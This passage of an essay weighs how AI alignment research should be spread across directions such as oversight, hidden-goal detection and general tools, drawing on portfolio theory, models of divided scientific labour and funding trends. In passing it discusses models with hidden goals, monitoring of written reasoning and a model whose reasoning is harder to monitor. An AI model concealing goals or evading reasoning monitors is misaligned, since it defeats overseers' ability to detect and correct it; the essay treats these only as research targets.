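Two teams that share an assumption do exactly as well as one large team, even if they otherwise work independently. The correlation between their results is 0.375. The field gains only when the second team would be right in circumstances where the first is wrong. This is the version of the portfolio argument that withstands the objection about variance, because spreading effort in this way raises the chance of success as well as making results less variable.

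The gains shrink quickly as the budget is split among more teams. In the same calculation, three teams with unrelated assumptions reach 38 percent and ten reach 41 percent. Going from one team to two adds 6 points, while going from two to ten adds only 5, before counting the cost of running ten very small teams.

### Assumptions that approaches share

Krakovna sorted safety research by its assumptions, the most important being how closely future AI systems would resemble present ones. Researchers who expect a close resemblance tend to run experiments on current systems, while those who don't tend to work from first principles or look for safer designs. In 2017, safety researchers in industry assumed more similarity than those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked mainly on theory.

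Her other dimensions were about methods. Researchers could write down what they wanted an AI system to respect, or have it learn from human feedback. They could work with concrete rules or with abstract ideas such as harm. They could assume that an advanced system would be a single agent, or that it would be made of many separately trained parts that check one another. She suggested that methods from opposite ends of a dimension could back each other up. A system might have both a direct instruction to keep the air breathable and a general concept of harm that included air pollution, so it would still protect the air if either failed.

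On this view, a research programme can deserve funding even if most people in the field doubt it. Krakovna called MIRI's research somewhat controversial, but considered it quite useful to the field because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions. Exploring a different assumption is valuable only if that assumption is also reasonably likely, and Krakovna wrote of covering the *reasonable* assumptions. If the unpopular assumption in the 40 percent example had a 5 percent chance of being true, the half-size team would have a 2.5 percent chance of success. The chance that either it or an independent team at 20 percent succeeded would be 22 percent, well below the 30 percent of a single large team.

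Approaches with different names can share an unnoticed assumption. One group, working on oversight, might give human judges access to a model's written reasoning to help them grade its work. Another might search the same reasoning for hidden goals. The two look like a hedge in the example table because they address different threat models, but both depend on being able to monitor the reasoning. A model such as GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning is harder to monitor, therefore weakens both. Nearly every approach also assumes that developers will adopt a good method once it exists, and adding a second technical team doesn't hedge against the possibility that they refuse.

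How people enter the field can add to the correlation. In the discussion memo *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Kidd (2023) called for research agendas with "decorrelated failure modes" and for more people able to lead them. He thought new leaders would develop fastest by absorbing experienced mentors' thinking. That saves them from predictable mistakes, but a dozen new teams whose leaders all learned from three mentors may share those mentors' errors. Kidd responded that students should take in a mentor's views without deferring to them, and he cited students in the MATS training programme who had published useful criticism of their mentors' agendas. Such criticism is some evidence of independence, though a student can reject a mentor's method and keep its underlying assumption.

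If one grantmaker picks every project, the projects also share that person's mistakes. Krakovna mentioned a proposal to filter applications for quality and then choose among the good ones by lottery. This would give up any skill grantmakers have at ranking good applications, but they may not have much when the ranking depends on which threat model they believe.

### Reasons to concentrate

A researcher working alone on a problem has nobody to check her ideas, build her tools or replace her when she leaves. The second and third people to join her may therefore add more than she did, so returns can increase before they diminish.

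One way to represent this is to suppose that the first m people in each direction produce nothing directly, because they build tools and learn what the problem is. Payoffs then grow with the square root of the number of people beyond m, scaled so that 100 people still earn the full payoff in the example table. The illustrative totals at p = 0.5 are:

| People needed before results (m) | Oversight only | Oversight and general tools | All three directions |
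|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 30 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

The best number of directions falls from three to two to one as m rises from 10 to 30. If m is 30 and the field funds all three directions, getting them started takes 90 of its 100 people.

Some work helps only when it is complete, and a field that hedges across such work may finish none of it. A method that finds half of all hidden goals may be of little use if a system with one undetected goal is still dangerous, and developers can't use a half-finished training procedure. Suppose payoffs grow with the square of effort, a case of increasing returns in which half the people achieve a quarter of the result. At p = 0.5, an even split between oversight and detection would then be worth about 2.6 points, compared with 6 for oversight alone.

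Increasing returns can also require a field to spread its effort when it has to complete several parts together. For example, if two threat models are both correct, the field may have to solve both problems. Suppose the chance of solving each problem equals its share of the effort, and the two outcomes are independent. If the first problem gets a share x, the chance of solving both is x(1 − x), which is highest at an even split and zero if everyone works on one problem. The same applies to developing a method and getting developers to use it. The field would have to divide its people even if it knew everything in advance, because it would need all the parts.

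So the best number of directions for the same 100 people depends on whether returns follow the square-root curve, teams need a minimum size, or work must be completed before it is useful. Disagreements about whether the field should diversify often come from disagreements about which of these describes research. The right description probably varies by direction. Five people running small experiments on how training shapes goals can produce something useful, while work on a procedure for certifying that a network has no hidden goals may produce nothing useful until it is finished.

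### Threat models, methods and worldviews

A field can spread its effort across threat models, across methods for addressing one threat model, or across views of what matters, and each has different arguments for it.

Methods aimed at the same threat model come closest to the case where one success is enough. If a field has two ways of detecting hidden goals and one works, it may not matter that the other fails. But all such methods are nearly worthless if alignment failures turn out to be visible without them, so a field that doubts the threat model gains little by adding another detection method.

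Spreading effort across threat models protects against that mistake, but success under one threat model can't make up for failure under another. The argument for spreading effort depends on either diminishing returns within each direction or minimax regret.

A list of funded topics may therefore show little about how well a field has hedged. Open Philanthropy (2025) described 21 research areas in its request for proposals on technical safety research. It marked some as favourites and warned that it would hold others to a high bar. The request deliberately weights a wide range of topics, but to see how it spreads effort over threat models, someone would have to estimate the value of each area if hidden goals never arose and if they always did.

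Karnofsky, whose subject was broader, used *worldview* for a set of highly debatable beliefs, about values as well as facts, that favours one kind of giving. One worldview might favour charities for the world's poorest people, another farm animals, and another the prevention of global catastrophes. His employer estimated at the time that the best global health charity saved a year of human life for about $100, and that campaigns against cages improved hens' lives by the equivalent of one hen-year for about a cent. On those estimates, the hen campaigns would be 10,000 times as good to someone who values the two kinds of year equally, and worthless to someone who thinks hens have no moral importance.

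Karnofsky granted that if one worldview looked orders of magnitude better than the rest, it should get all the money. He thought the plausible ones were much closer than that, after allowing for doubts about the whole method of estimating. He then considered ten worldviews, with one five times as good as each of the others. If ten times the money does only twice the good, putting everything behind the best one achieves 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while dividing the money equally achieves 5 + 9 = 14. Equal division does more good as long as the best worldview is less than nine times as good as each of the others.

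That argument, which is about diminishing returns, applies directly to alignment, but Karnofsky's other main argument does not. He imagined people with different values agreeing on how to use money before knowing who would have it. They might agree that whoever ended up rich should give some to each person's favourite cause, up to the point where returns fall off. If a tenth of the money achieves half the good that all of it would, the rich person gives up at most half of what she could have achieved by her own values, and the others benefit enormously. The bargain makes sense because no discovery would settle their disagreement.

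Researchers who believe different threat models mostly disagree about facts. They want to prevent the same catastrophe but expect it to have different causes. A bargain between them might reduce conflict, but giving each camp a share of the effort just because it exists would reward people for forming camps. A smaller part of the disagreement is about values, since some people might not regard the slow loss of influence over the future that Christiano describes as a catastrophe. Karnofsky's bargain is a reasonable model for that part.

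Karnofsky also valued keeping options open. A funder with experienced staff in several causes can expand quickly in any of them if its views change, and he expected his own to change within ten years. The same is true of research directions, as with the early specialists in an adaptive plan. He limited his advice to large funders and didn't think someone giving even $100,000 a year should divide the money between worldviews.

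### More money and few people to lead the work

Funding for the field may soon grow a great deal. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. In early 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the pledge was worth $37.8 billion, nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, had ever given away. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and at its new valuation of $1.5 trillion the pledge is worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Nobody knows how much will go to alignment, and charities from global health to animal welfare hope for some of the money. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their own shares until next spring.

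In *The Value of Diversifying*, Cotton-Barratt argued that a community should work in more areas as it grows, because a larger community is more likely to reach diminishing returns in each area and can support more kinds of specialist. He was writing about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources.

Growth changes how many directions a field should pursue when each direction has a minimum size. Diminishing returns alone don't have this effect. Under the square-root rule, the shares are 44, 25 and 31 percent whether the field has 100 researchers or 10,000. In the example with m = 30, a field with 100 new researchers does best to put them all on oversight work. With 200, oversight alone is worth 9.4 points, oversight and general tools together are worth 11.0, and all three directions are worth 11.3. The larger field does best to pursue all three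 because it can spare the researchers needed to get them started.

Growth also changes which mistakes do the most harm. When money is scarce, a bad grant displaces a good one, but when it is plentiful, the greater loss may come from leaving a good project unfunded because it doesn't fit the usual criteria. Cotton-Barratt warned about the opposite danger, that people would use "diversity" to defend whatever they found attractive. A funder can partly guard against that by requiring applicants with unusual projects to name the assumption their project would cover and explain why it is plausible.

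People also disagree about how near the field is to diminishing returns. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) described efforts to reduce AI risk as profoundly underfunded. If so, more money for the best directions may still achieve nearly as much as the money before it, and a funder should concentrate more than the square-root rule suggests. The article also argued that new funders would create a more effective coalition behind the work. Having several funders who judge independently would also help because their mistakes would be less correlated than one funder's.

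However, money may not be what limits the field. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches funders with scientific projects, told KSL that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Kidd argued in 2023 that the scarce resource was research leads, people who understand a threat model well enough to keep choosing useful problems as AI changes. He thought engineers and research assistants were easier to train or hire. He reported that Redwood Research had shrunk partly because it couldn't find or train more research managers. In his view, alignment organisations should stay small because they lose focus when they outgrow their managers.

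If Kidd is still right, a funder with money for twenty directions but leads for six can pursue only six. It could pay for more assistants in each, with steeply diminishing returns, or pay experienced people to train new leads. Training delays current research so that the funder can spread its effort later, and if timelines are short, there may not be time for that. Kidd drew nearly the opposite lesson from short timelines. He thought the field needed more teams working at once because existing teams might not have time to do everything in sequence.

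Cotton-Barratt thought people searching for new focus areas were more likely to find new methods than new moral causes. The world is complicated and people find new ways of doing things all the time, but they have rarely discovered an important new moral problem. The same may be true in alignment, where a new method could come from any of hundreds of researchers with different skills. If the search turns up something much better, the field should move people to it, and may end up working in no more directions than before.

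### What a field would have to measure

To decide how to divide its effort, a field would first need to know how many people work in each direction now. Counting them is hard because a laboratory may not disclose how its researchers spend their time, and much of their work would fit under two headings.

It would also need the expected payoff of each direction, which includes p, and a rough idea of how payoffs grow with effort. Nobody can observe reductions in the probability of catastrophe, so researchers would have to measure a substitute. For example, they could plant hidden goals in test models and compare how many a team of five and a team of twenty find in the same time. If the larger team finds four times as many, returns look proportional to team size over that range. If it finds twice as many, they look proportional to the square root of team size. Real hidden goals might be much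 harder to find than planted ones, but the shape of the curve might still carry over.

Minimum team size should be easier to estimate, because the field has a history. Someone could record how many people worked on each successful direction, and for how long, before it produced a result that outsiders used. The sample would also have to include directions that never produced anything, or the estimate would be too low.

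To judge how correlated the approaches are, researchers could list the assumptions behind each one and estimate how likely it would be to work if another failed. They could also watch for events that damage several methods together, such as a new design that makes models' reasoning harder to read. A few such events would be better evidence of correlation than the names of the methods.

Learning how returns change with the number of researchers is worth more effort than calculating precise shares, and a field that knew this could set the shares roughly. With square-root returns and p = 0.5, giving each direction a third of the researchers yields 8.95 points in the example table, while the best possible division yields 9.01. With proportional returns, equal thirds yields 5.2 points, while assigning everyone to oversight yields 6. With a minimum team size of 30, equal thirds yields only 3.4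 points, and oversight alone still yields 6.

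## What an individual researcher should do

A field can divide its effort equally among three research directions by putting a third of its people in each, so no individual researcher has to split her week three ways. The main arguments for spreading effort apply to amounts large enough to change what the next unit of effort achieves, and one person's work is rarely that large.

Suppose payoffs grow with the square root of effort, p is 0.5 and 44 people already work on oversight. With the example table's invented payoffs, a 45th researcher adds about 0.045 points and a 46th adds about 1 percent less. If work on detection were exactly as valuable at the margin, a researcher who split her time between the two would achieve less than half a percent more than if she chose one. Keeping up with two literatures and two sets of tools would probably reduce her output by much more than that.

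### Small donors

People who give modest sums to charity face nearly the same choice. Landsburg (1997) argued in *Giving your all* that a donor who cares about the recipients, and whose gift is small compared with the problem, should give everything to one charity. He imagines a donor who plans to give first to the aid organisation CARE and then to the American Cancer Society. She wouldn't redirect her first gift if she heard that a stranger was also giving to CARE. Her own first gift changes CARE's needs no more than the stranger's does, so she has no reason to send the second one elsewhere. Landsburg suspected that people often diversify because giving to several causes feels good.

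Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, agrees about simple cases and rejects the popular reply that donors may reasonably be risk-averse. He thinks people may be cautious about their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others. On that view, a researcher shouldn't pick general tools just to be certain of having helped.

Snowden thinks the best reasons for splitting donations are more persuasive for large grantmakers than for typical donors. A researcher who chooses projects for a team of twenty is more like a large grantmaker than a typical donor.

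*Philanthropic diversification*, a short reference entry, lists several exceptions. A donor might learn more about charities she supports, or become discouraged if her only charity fails. New evidence might change her mind between gifts. Her gift might also be large enough, or the charity small enough, that returns diminish. This last exception can apply to researchers, since a third person makes a team of two 50% larger.

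The entry's remaining exception is that everybody might give to the same charity at once. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* predicts that donors will avoid this if they give to the best charity until it has no room for more money and later donors give to the second best. That works when people choose in turn and can see what earlier donors did.

### A hundred researchers who choose alone

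Suppose 100 researchers choose directions without consulting one another, and payoffs are proportional to effort. Each researcher accounts for a hundredth of the payoffs in the example table, so her largest regret is 0.06 points for oversight work, 0.09 for detection and 0.05 for general tools. If all 100 minimise their own largest regret, they all choose general tools. The field's largest regret is then 5 points, but a 60/40 split between oversight and detection would have reduced it to 3.6.

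Having each researcher consider the field's regret instead of her own helps only partly. If everyone started on general tools, people would move to oversight one at a time, because each move would lower the field's largest regret. They would stop once 25 had moved, when the regret would be 3.75 points in both states. Any single move from there would raise the largest regret. To lower it further, at least eleven people would have to move together, five to oversight and six to detection.

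Choosing at random would solve most of the problem. If each researcher chooses oversight with 60 percent probability and detection with 40 percent, her largest expected regret is 0.036 points, compared with 0.05 for general tools. The field will usually end up within ten people of the 60/40 split, and its largest regret will average about 3.9 points. Few people would choose a career this way, but someone who finds two directions almost equally good loses little by choosing between them at random.

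Researchers who maximise expected value with the same p also make the same choice. At p = 0.5 they all choose oversight. A central planner with the same p would want this too if payoffs were proportional. With square-root payoffs, however, the field gets an expected 6 points, compared with 9 under the best division. Researchers can avoid this loss by choosing in turn if everyone can see what earlier researchers chose, since each newcomer then joins the direction with the highest marginal value.

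Newcomers who all react to the same news can overcrowd a neglected area. Suppose 80 people work on oversight and 10 each on detection and general tools, and 100 newcomers read that general tools are the most neglected. If they all go into general tools, they add about 3.7 points, compared with 4.4 if they spread out in the best way.

Now suppose the researchers disagree. Sixty of them put p above 0.4, forty put it below, and each maximises expected value under proportional payoffs. The sixty choose oversight and the forty choose detection, so the field reaches the division that minimises its largest regret without anyone planning it.

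### When disagreement helps the field

Nothing pushes the number of people with p above 0.4 towards 60, so the exact match is luck. The field can benefit without an exact match, because any split with 45 to 83 people on oversight and the rest on detection keeps the largest regret below the 5 points that general tools would give.

But expected value matters as well as regret. If the best available estimate of p is 0.5 and payoffs are proportional, the 60/40 division has an expected value of 5.4 points, compared with 6 if everyone had agreed on oversight, so disagreement lowers the field's expected value by 0.6 points. With square-root payoffs, the same division is worth 7.5 points and unanimous oversight is still worth 6.

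Researchers differ in *research taste*, their sense of which problems are promising. These differences are most useful when returns diminish quickly, or when the field needs only one approach to succeed and the approaches rest on different assumptions. They are also more useful when people hold their views for different reasons instead of taking them from the same few mentors.

The table below uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. The researchers form groups of equal size, and everyone in a group shares an opinion. Each group's opinion is independent of the others and has a 60 percent chance of favouring oversight; otherwise it favours detection.

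| Independent opinions among 100 researchers | Chance that the field's largest regret exceeds 5 points |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.1% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 1 | 100% |

A dominant funder can have the same effect as a single shared opinion. If the funder pays only for oversight work, it hardly matters that forty researchers privately think detection is better.

Researchers follow fashion by inferring that a popular topic is a good one. A student who sees that most new papers are about detection may conclude that experts have good reasons to prefer it, when many of the experts drew the same conclusion from earlier papers. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, a guide to coordination from a careers advice organisation, describes such an *information cascade* using rumours. One person's bad impression of Bob gives Cate a bad impression too, and David, who hears from both, mistakes these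 for two independent impressions.

### Models of divided scientific labour

Scientists mostly divide their work without a plan. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* describes them as combining their own discoveries with what they learn from others, while responding to grants, prizes and prestige. Philosophers have built models to find out when this divides the work well.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, gave the problem its usual form. In an example quoted in *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, the evidence on the morning of 23 April 1787 favours the phlogiston theory of burning over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49. An experiment at noon reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the better-supported theory, the profession soon changes sides, and at any moment almost nobody is developing the alternative. Alignment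 researchers would do the same if they all moved from p = 0.41 to p = 0.39.

In Kitcher's model, a method's chance of success rises with the number of scientists who use it, and the community wants the best chance that some method will work. Scientists who care only about being right crowd into the most promising method. Those who want credit also consider how many rivals they would have on each method, which can make them more useful to the community.

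An invented example shows how competition for credit can divide researchers well between methods. Either method A or method B is correct, with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. The correct method is certain to succeed if all 100 researchers use it. With fewer, its chance of success is proportional to the square root of the number using it. If all 100 use A, the field has a 60 percent chance of success and each researcher has a 0.6 percent chance of getting the credit. A researcher who switched to B alone would have a 4 percent chance. Researchers keep switching until the chance of credit is the same on both methods, with about 69 on A and 31 on B. The field's chance of success is then about 72 percent, the highest that any split can give.

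The credit-seekers' division matches the best one exactly only because of the square-root curve. If B produced nothing until ten people joined it, no credit-seeker would go first, and all 100 would stay on A.

Strevens (2003) argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that the priority rule, which gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, allocates effort especially well when a second success would bring society little extra benefit. That condition seems doubtful for hidden-goal detection, where a second method might catch systems that the first one misses. Romero also points out that this defence assumes findings replicate. Rewarding only the first result gives people little reason to check it, and a detection method that developers wrongly trust could be worse than none.

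In *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor* (2010), Muldoon and Weisberg questioned Kitcher's and Strevens's models, which assume that scientists know how everyone else is distributed across projects and how each project's chance of success depends on the number of people working on it. Weisberg's research summary, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, reports that slightly weakening these two assumptions produces qualitatively different behaviour. Alignment researchers can only roughly guess at either, so ambition alone may not distribute them well across projects.

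Weisberg and Muldoon proposed a different kind of model in 2009. Research approaches are points on a landscape, and the height of each point represents the importance of what a scientist would learn there. Simulated scientists explore the landscape without knowing the heights in advance. "Followers" tend towards places that others have already visited, while "mavericks" avoid them. Groups of followers did better when they included some mavericks.

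Thoma pointed out that, on these results, a group of only mavericks would do even better, so the model doesn't fully demonstrate a benefit from dividing labour. In 2015, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson traced some of the model's conclusions to errors and argued that deliberately seeking novelty isn't necessarily the best strategy.

Thoma's own model does show a gain from combining two types of scientist, "explorers" and "extractors". But the explorers in these mixed groups always did worse at finding significant results. Scientists who care about their own record would therefore avoid exploring unless they were also rewarded for novelty. An alignment funder who judges researchers in unpopular directions only by their own results may discourage work that makes others more productive.

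Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) is about how long a community should stay divided. Simulated scientists choose between two methods, observe their own and their neighbours' results, and update their opinions. When everyone sees all the results, a run of bad luck can turn the whole group against the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups are more reliable if information spreads slowly or if their members begin with strong opinions, but a group with both features can stay divided long after the evidence should have settled the question.

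Zollman's historical example is research into the cause of stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the bacterial explanation, which turned out in the 1980s to be right. However, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found in 2017 that slower communication helps only in a fairly narrow range of hard problems, those with few scientists, little data and only a small difference between the methods.

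Alignment may fall within that range, but it differs from the models in the evidence researchers receive. Zollman's scientists keep getting results that bear on which method is better. Alignment researchers get many results about present systems but hardly any that clearly favour one threat model, so stubborn disagreement could last until it is too late to converge. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a 2013 review of these models, concludes that many of the benefits of dividing labour come from differences among scientists. The critics' work suggests that how large those benefits are depends heavily on the setting, and nobody has fitted such a model to alignment research.

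### Choosing a direction

80,000 Hours recommends the portfolio approach, a name it takes from Cotton-Barratt. The members of a community list the best opportunities open to the community and work out the ideal allocation of people. Each member then looks for the choice that would best move the community towards that allocation. In practice, a researcher can estimate how many people now work on each research direction, find where one more person would add the most, and adjust for her own abilities.

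In the field with 80 people on oversight and 10 on each of the others, one more average researcher adds these amounts, in percentage points, assuming square-root payoffs. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Direction | People now | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight work | 80 | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.042 |
| Hidden-goal detection | 10 | 0.102 | 0.069 | 0.048 |
| General tools | 10 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

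An individual researcher should choose detection if her p is below about 0.43 and general tools if it is above. Oversight is never best. Even a researcher who was certain that failures would be visible would add only 0.056 points by working on oversight, because so many people already do. If payoffs were proportional to effort, crowding wouldn't matter and she could decide from p alone.

At p = 0.5, the researcher should join oversight despite the crowding if she would be more than 2.3 times as productive there as in general tools. Differences of that size don't seem unusual in research, particularly between a field someone knows well and one she would have to learn.

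80,000 Hours distinguishes *personal fit*, a person's ability compared with people who normally do a job, from *relative fit*, her ability compared with others in the community. Relative fit determines her *comparative advantage*. In an invented example, Asha could do 6 units of useful work a year in an oversight job or 5 in a detection job, while Ben could do 5 in oversight or 1 in detection. If there is one vacancy of each kind, the two of them produce 7 units when Asha takes the oversight job and 10 when she takes the detection job. Asha should therefore take the detection job, even though she would do less useful work there herself, provided that Ben will take the oversight job.

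People who worry about being replaceable often leave out the good their replacement would do elsewhere. Suppose Amy is considering a job in which she would do 10 units of good and Bob, who would otherwise get it, would do 8. If she takes it, Bob is free to do something else worth 5 units, so her contribution is 10 − 8 + 5 = 7. She should prefer this job to one worth 4 units that nobody else would do. But if Bob would leave alignment research altogether, her contribution would be only 2, and she should take the other job.

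A job-seeker can rarely list everyone else's options. 80,000 Hours suggests asking employers how her strengths compare with other applicants' and looking at surveys of which skills are scarce. How much weight she should give to relative fit depends on whether other people would change jobs in response.

### One's own probability or a pooled one

A researcher also has to decide how much weight to give her colleagues' estimates of p. Their opinions are evidence, so her best estimate usually lies between her first estimate and theirs. Suppose her first estimate is 0.7 and four colleagues each say 0.2. The average of all five is 0.3, which favours detection over oversight if payoffs are proportional. If the four colleagues got their view from the same mentor and she counts them as one, the average is 0.45, which favours oversight. Asking the colleagues for their reasons may be more useful than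 asking four more people for estimates.

A researcher should keep her first impression separate from the pooled estimate when she talks to others. If everyone passes on a pooled figure, each newcomer counts the same evidence again. 80,000 Hours similarly advises sharing the reasons for an assessment of a person as well as the verdict.

Researchers who act on a pooled p will still spread out if they pay attention to crowding, so pooling needn't remove the benefit of their disagreement. Acting on one's own p makes most sense when returns diminish quickly but nobody can see how crowded each direction is, because differences of opinion are then the main thing that keeps researchers from all choosing the same direction. It also makes sense for someone with evidence that her colleagues haven't seen.

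When two directions look nearly equal to a researcher, she can let her colleagues' opinions decide. Under proportional payoffs at p = 0.42, she adds only 0.003 points more in oversight than in detection. If her colleagues put p at 0.2, they think she would add 0.03 points more in detection. 80,000 Hours recommends compromise in such cases, partly because her colleagues may be right and partly because goodwill makes later cooperation easier.

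Researchers have more reason to defer to others when their work could do harm. Suppose ten researchers know of a technique that would make dangerous systems more capable, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it safe to publish. If they all act on their own judgement, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of them publishes it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas called this the *unilateralist's curse*. 80,000 Hours suggests following the median view when an action is risky. A researcher who works on an unpopular research direction usually risks only her own time, so she has much less reason to wait for a majority.

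### Exploring and switching

Someone new to the field may not know what she is good at. Suppose she has ten years of work ahead and two directions that look equally valuable. In each, she is equally likely to be ordinary or twice as productive, and she could find out which in a three-month trial. If she commits to one immediately, she can expect 180 months' worth of ordinary work. If she tries one first and switches to the other if she is only ordinary at it, she can expect about 205, even if the trial produces nothing.

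With only two years ahead, the figures are 36 and 36.75, so the trial is barely worthwhile. A researcher who expects dangerous systems very soon should therefore explore less and use the skills she already has.

Exploration is more valuable to the field than to the person doing it, because a researcher who discovers a better direction can tell everyone else. As a very rough rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours suggests that a community spend 5 to 30 percent of its resources on gaining information. For 100 alignment researchers, that would mean 5 to 30 people testing new approaches or studying which threat models are right.

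Transferable skills, such as training models and designing experiments, make it easier to change direction when p changes. But 80,000 Hours warns that a community whose members all keep their options open ends up without experts, and says its own past advice contributed to the problem. It now favours going one or two steps further towards specialisation. For an alignment researcher, this probably means learning methods that several directions use, then applying them to one direction for long enough to become unusually good at it.

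Established researchers need a stronger reason to move. If retraining takes two years, the new direction must be at least 1.25 times as valuable per year as the old one for someone with ten years left, and at least twice as valuable for someone with four. In the field with 80 people on oversight, an average oversight researcher would add about 2.3 times as much by working on general tools, so at p = 0.5 the move would be worthwhile if she had more than about three and a half years left.

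Newcomers can respond to crowding with much less extra effort than established researchers, since they have to train for some direction anyway. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division of labour depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand. Alignment training programmes could help a lot by placing students in neglected directions before they specialise.

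### Choosing without a headcount

These calculations all use the number of people already in each direction. Nobody knows those numbers, but a rough ratio is often enough to choose. At p = 0.5 with square-root payoffs, an average researcher should prefer general tools to oversight whenever oversight has more than 1.44 times as many people. If she guesses that 80 people work on oversight and 10 on general tools, each figure could be wrong by a factor of two and general tools would still be the better choice, because the ratio would be at least 2. If she guesses 14 and 10, she can't tell which is better, but a modest error would make little difference because the marginal values are close.

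Her guess can still be badly biased. People in a laboratory that specialises in oversight mostly meet others who work on it, and may overestimate how much of the field does the same. Muldoon and Weisberg's criticism of the earlier models applies here, because researchers who respond only to what they see nearby may spread out locally and still leave the field unbalanced. Asking a funder who reads applications from many groups would probably help more than counting colleagues.

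Broad categories also hide differences that matter to a researcher choosing a project. Eighty people may work on oversight while nobody works on an important problem within it. She can look for such gaps without knowing the size of the whole field, by asking who is working on a problem and why others stopped.

If she can't make even a rough estimate of crowding, she should give more weight to her abilities, which she can test.
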